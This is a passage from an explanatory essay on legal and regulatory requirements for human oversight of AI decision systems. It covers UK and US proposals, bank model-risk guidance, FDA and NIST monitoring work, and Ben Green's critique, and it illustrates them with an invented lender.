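Proposed US laws vary widely in their wording. SSRC's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds that some bills forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, while others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker or call for "meaningful review". An officer who approves every recommendation without checking it could claim to be the final decision-maker, but could hardly claim to have reviewed the recommendations meaningfully.

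### The parliamentary committee's proposals

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It also argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the risks.

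*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a post by a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, reports the committee's view that the mere presence of a person is not enough. The committee says reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need permission and enough time to act on that view.

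Many advisory arrangements would fail this test if courts applied it strictly. People who see a recommendation before forming their own view often can't tell how much it influenced them. The best evidence of an independent view is an answer the person recorded before seeing the recommendation.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations in the report, none of which is law. One would require organisations to disclose and fully explain their use of AI systems with significant effects. The government's response was due by 14 November, but according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), it had not appeared by 1 December.

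### The duty to ask whether the system still works

British public authorities must also take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to answer the right question, even when an official makes the decision. This duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, but the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with replacing them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them, and the courts ruled against him.

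Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty covers the system as well as the facts of the case. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that its developers tested before the benefit rules changed. An official reads each file carefully but relies heavily on the model's score, and nobody asks whether the model has been tested since. On Huq's argument, the decisions might be unlawful. When conditions change, this duty would be a more useful safeguard than requiring a signature, because someone would have to ask whether the old test results still apply.

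The duty to make inquiries would not be easy to enforce. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability can become essential to a rational decision. The duty also binds only public bodies, so a private lender's customers could not invoke it.

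### American banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The new guidance covers several of the problems that arise when conditions change.

A bank should monitor whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's products, clients or market conditions change. If the model doesn't, the bank may need to adjust it, rebuild it or apply an overlay, which is a judgement-based correction to the model's output. For example, after energy prices rise, the invented lender could add five percentage points to every restaurant's estimated risk. A restaurant at 17% would move to 22%, above the 20% at which the lender refuses. The overlay applies the same correction to every restaurant, whereas individual officers might each make a different one. But the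 five points are a guess until the lender has outcomes to check them against, so it should give the overlay an expiry date.

A bank that wants to use a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis and review its controls. The invented lender would need to do this before using a model built on two-year loans to judge five-year ones. The regulators suggest limits on use for a different case, when an urgent need leads a bank to use a model before anyone has validated it. A bank that hurriedly retrains a model during a crisis could be in that position, and might use the model only for small loans or monitor it more closely.

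The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. This goes further than letting loan officers override individual recommendations, because the experts question the model itself.

The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank that ignores a failing model therefore takes on legal as well as financial risk.

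The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), although the regulators expect banks to determine suitable controls for them through their own risk management. The guidance would cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not a language model that answers its officers' questions. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

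### Medical devices and unsettled methods

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in how AI-enabled devices perform after they enter use. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request created no new duties for hospitals or device makers.

Existing rules require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports are a poor way to detect a gradual loss of accuracy. If a model misses slightly more cases of sepsis each month, the individual cases may not look like device failures.

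In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. The condition concerns what the software allows doctors to do, so its legal status is the same whether they review the basis for its recommendations or accept them all unchecked.

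A regulator that wanted to require good monitoring would also struggle to specify it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report on three workshops and a review of 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST. They conclude that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still "nascent". Practitioners said they lacked agreed baselines, reliable data on true outcomes and good ways to detect drift. Some did not know what to do after finding an anomaly.

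The report focuses on generative AI and collects opinions rather than testing methods. Monitoring of ordinary credit models is more mature, as the statistical tests described earlier show. But buying a product is not enough to satisfy a manager's duty to monitor. The organisation also has to explain why its chosen test would detect the failures that matter to it, and what happens after an alarm.

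### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green makes the most direct challenge to these laws in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. Green argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a system's errors. As a result, Green says, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

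The heart-sound experiment supports the first objection, but the Allegheny screeners are a counterexample. Oversight of individual cases can work, but requiring it by law doesn't give reviewers information they lack.

The second objection is harder to test because Green's survey examined policy wording and existing research on human oversight, not how often agencies escape blame. It also concerns governments, and private firms may behave differently. Still, the parliamentary committee complained of a similar problem when it said developers pass on liability, and the officer who clicks would be easy to blame.

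Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes other than catching errors. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues (2023), who point out that people in such systems may also justify decisions, take responsibility for them or deliberately slow them down. An applicant may reasonably want someone to listen and give reasons, even if that person is no more accurate than the model.

Appeals can also improve accuracy, because applicants bring new information. If the model rejects a baker because energy prices are rising, the baker can show the lender a fixed-price energy contract. But appeals correct only wrongful refusals. Some of the 45 good firms that the invented lender wrongly refuses each month will appeal, but this won't help the lender identify the 35 firms that get loans and later default, because applicants don't contest approvals.

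Green's first objection is weakest against the power to stop a system. An officer who overrides a recommendation has to judge that case better than the model does, but suspending the model takes only good evidence that it is failing overall, which could come from an audit, an alarm or staff reports. For example, Michigan's hospital could pause its sepsis alerts without knowing which patients had sepsis.

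Green's alternative would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. This would move the burden from the officer who signs the decision to the managers who designed the arrangement.

The AI Act requires public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. They must describe their human oversight but need not show by experiment that it works. Utah's prescription pilots come closer to requiring such evidence, because a system advances only after physicians have checked its output.

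Green's approach has two weaknesses when conditions change. An approval rests on evidence from before the change, so it needs an expiry date and a retesting requirement. Public approval also takes time, which could delay a useful repair. An agency could reduce the delay by seeking approval in advance for its rules on suspension and retraining. A private lender can ask its board and an independent reviewer to approve the evidence, since it has no public vote.

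### Evidence to keep

An organisation can prepare for several of these rules with one set of records. The table shows what the invented lender might keep. The middle column lists what a manager under pressure is likely to produce, and the last column lists what would persuade a sceptical inspector.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officers understand the model's limits | Training certificates | Officers correctly sort sample applications into those inside and outside the limits |
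| Officers judge independently | A policy that lets them disagree | Answers recorded before they see the recommendation, and the share of planted errors they catch |
| A person decides every case | A signature on every file | Logs of what the officer examined, for refusals as well as approvals |
| The lender monitors the model | A contract for monitoring software | Error rates from real outcomes, and a record of who acted on each alarm |
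| Someone can stop the model | A written procedure | A dated drill in which the deputy suspended it and officers kept up with applications |
| Applicants can contest a decision | An email address | The number of appeals, the time each took and the share that succeeded |

If the records show that officers catch only 2 of 20 planted errors, the lender can no longer rely on their reviews as a safeguard. It should either give the officers more time or better information, or treat the decisions as automated and give applicants the rights that apply to automated decisions.
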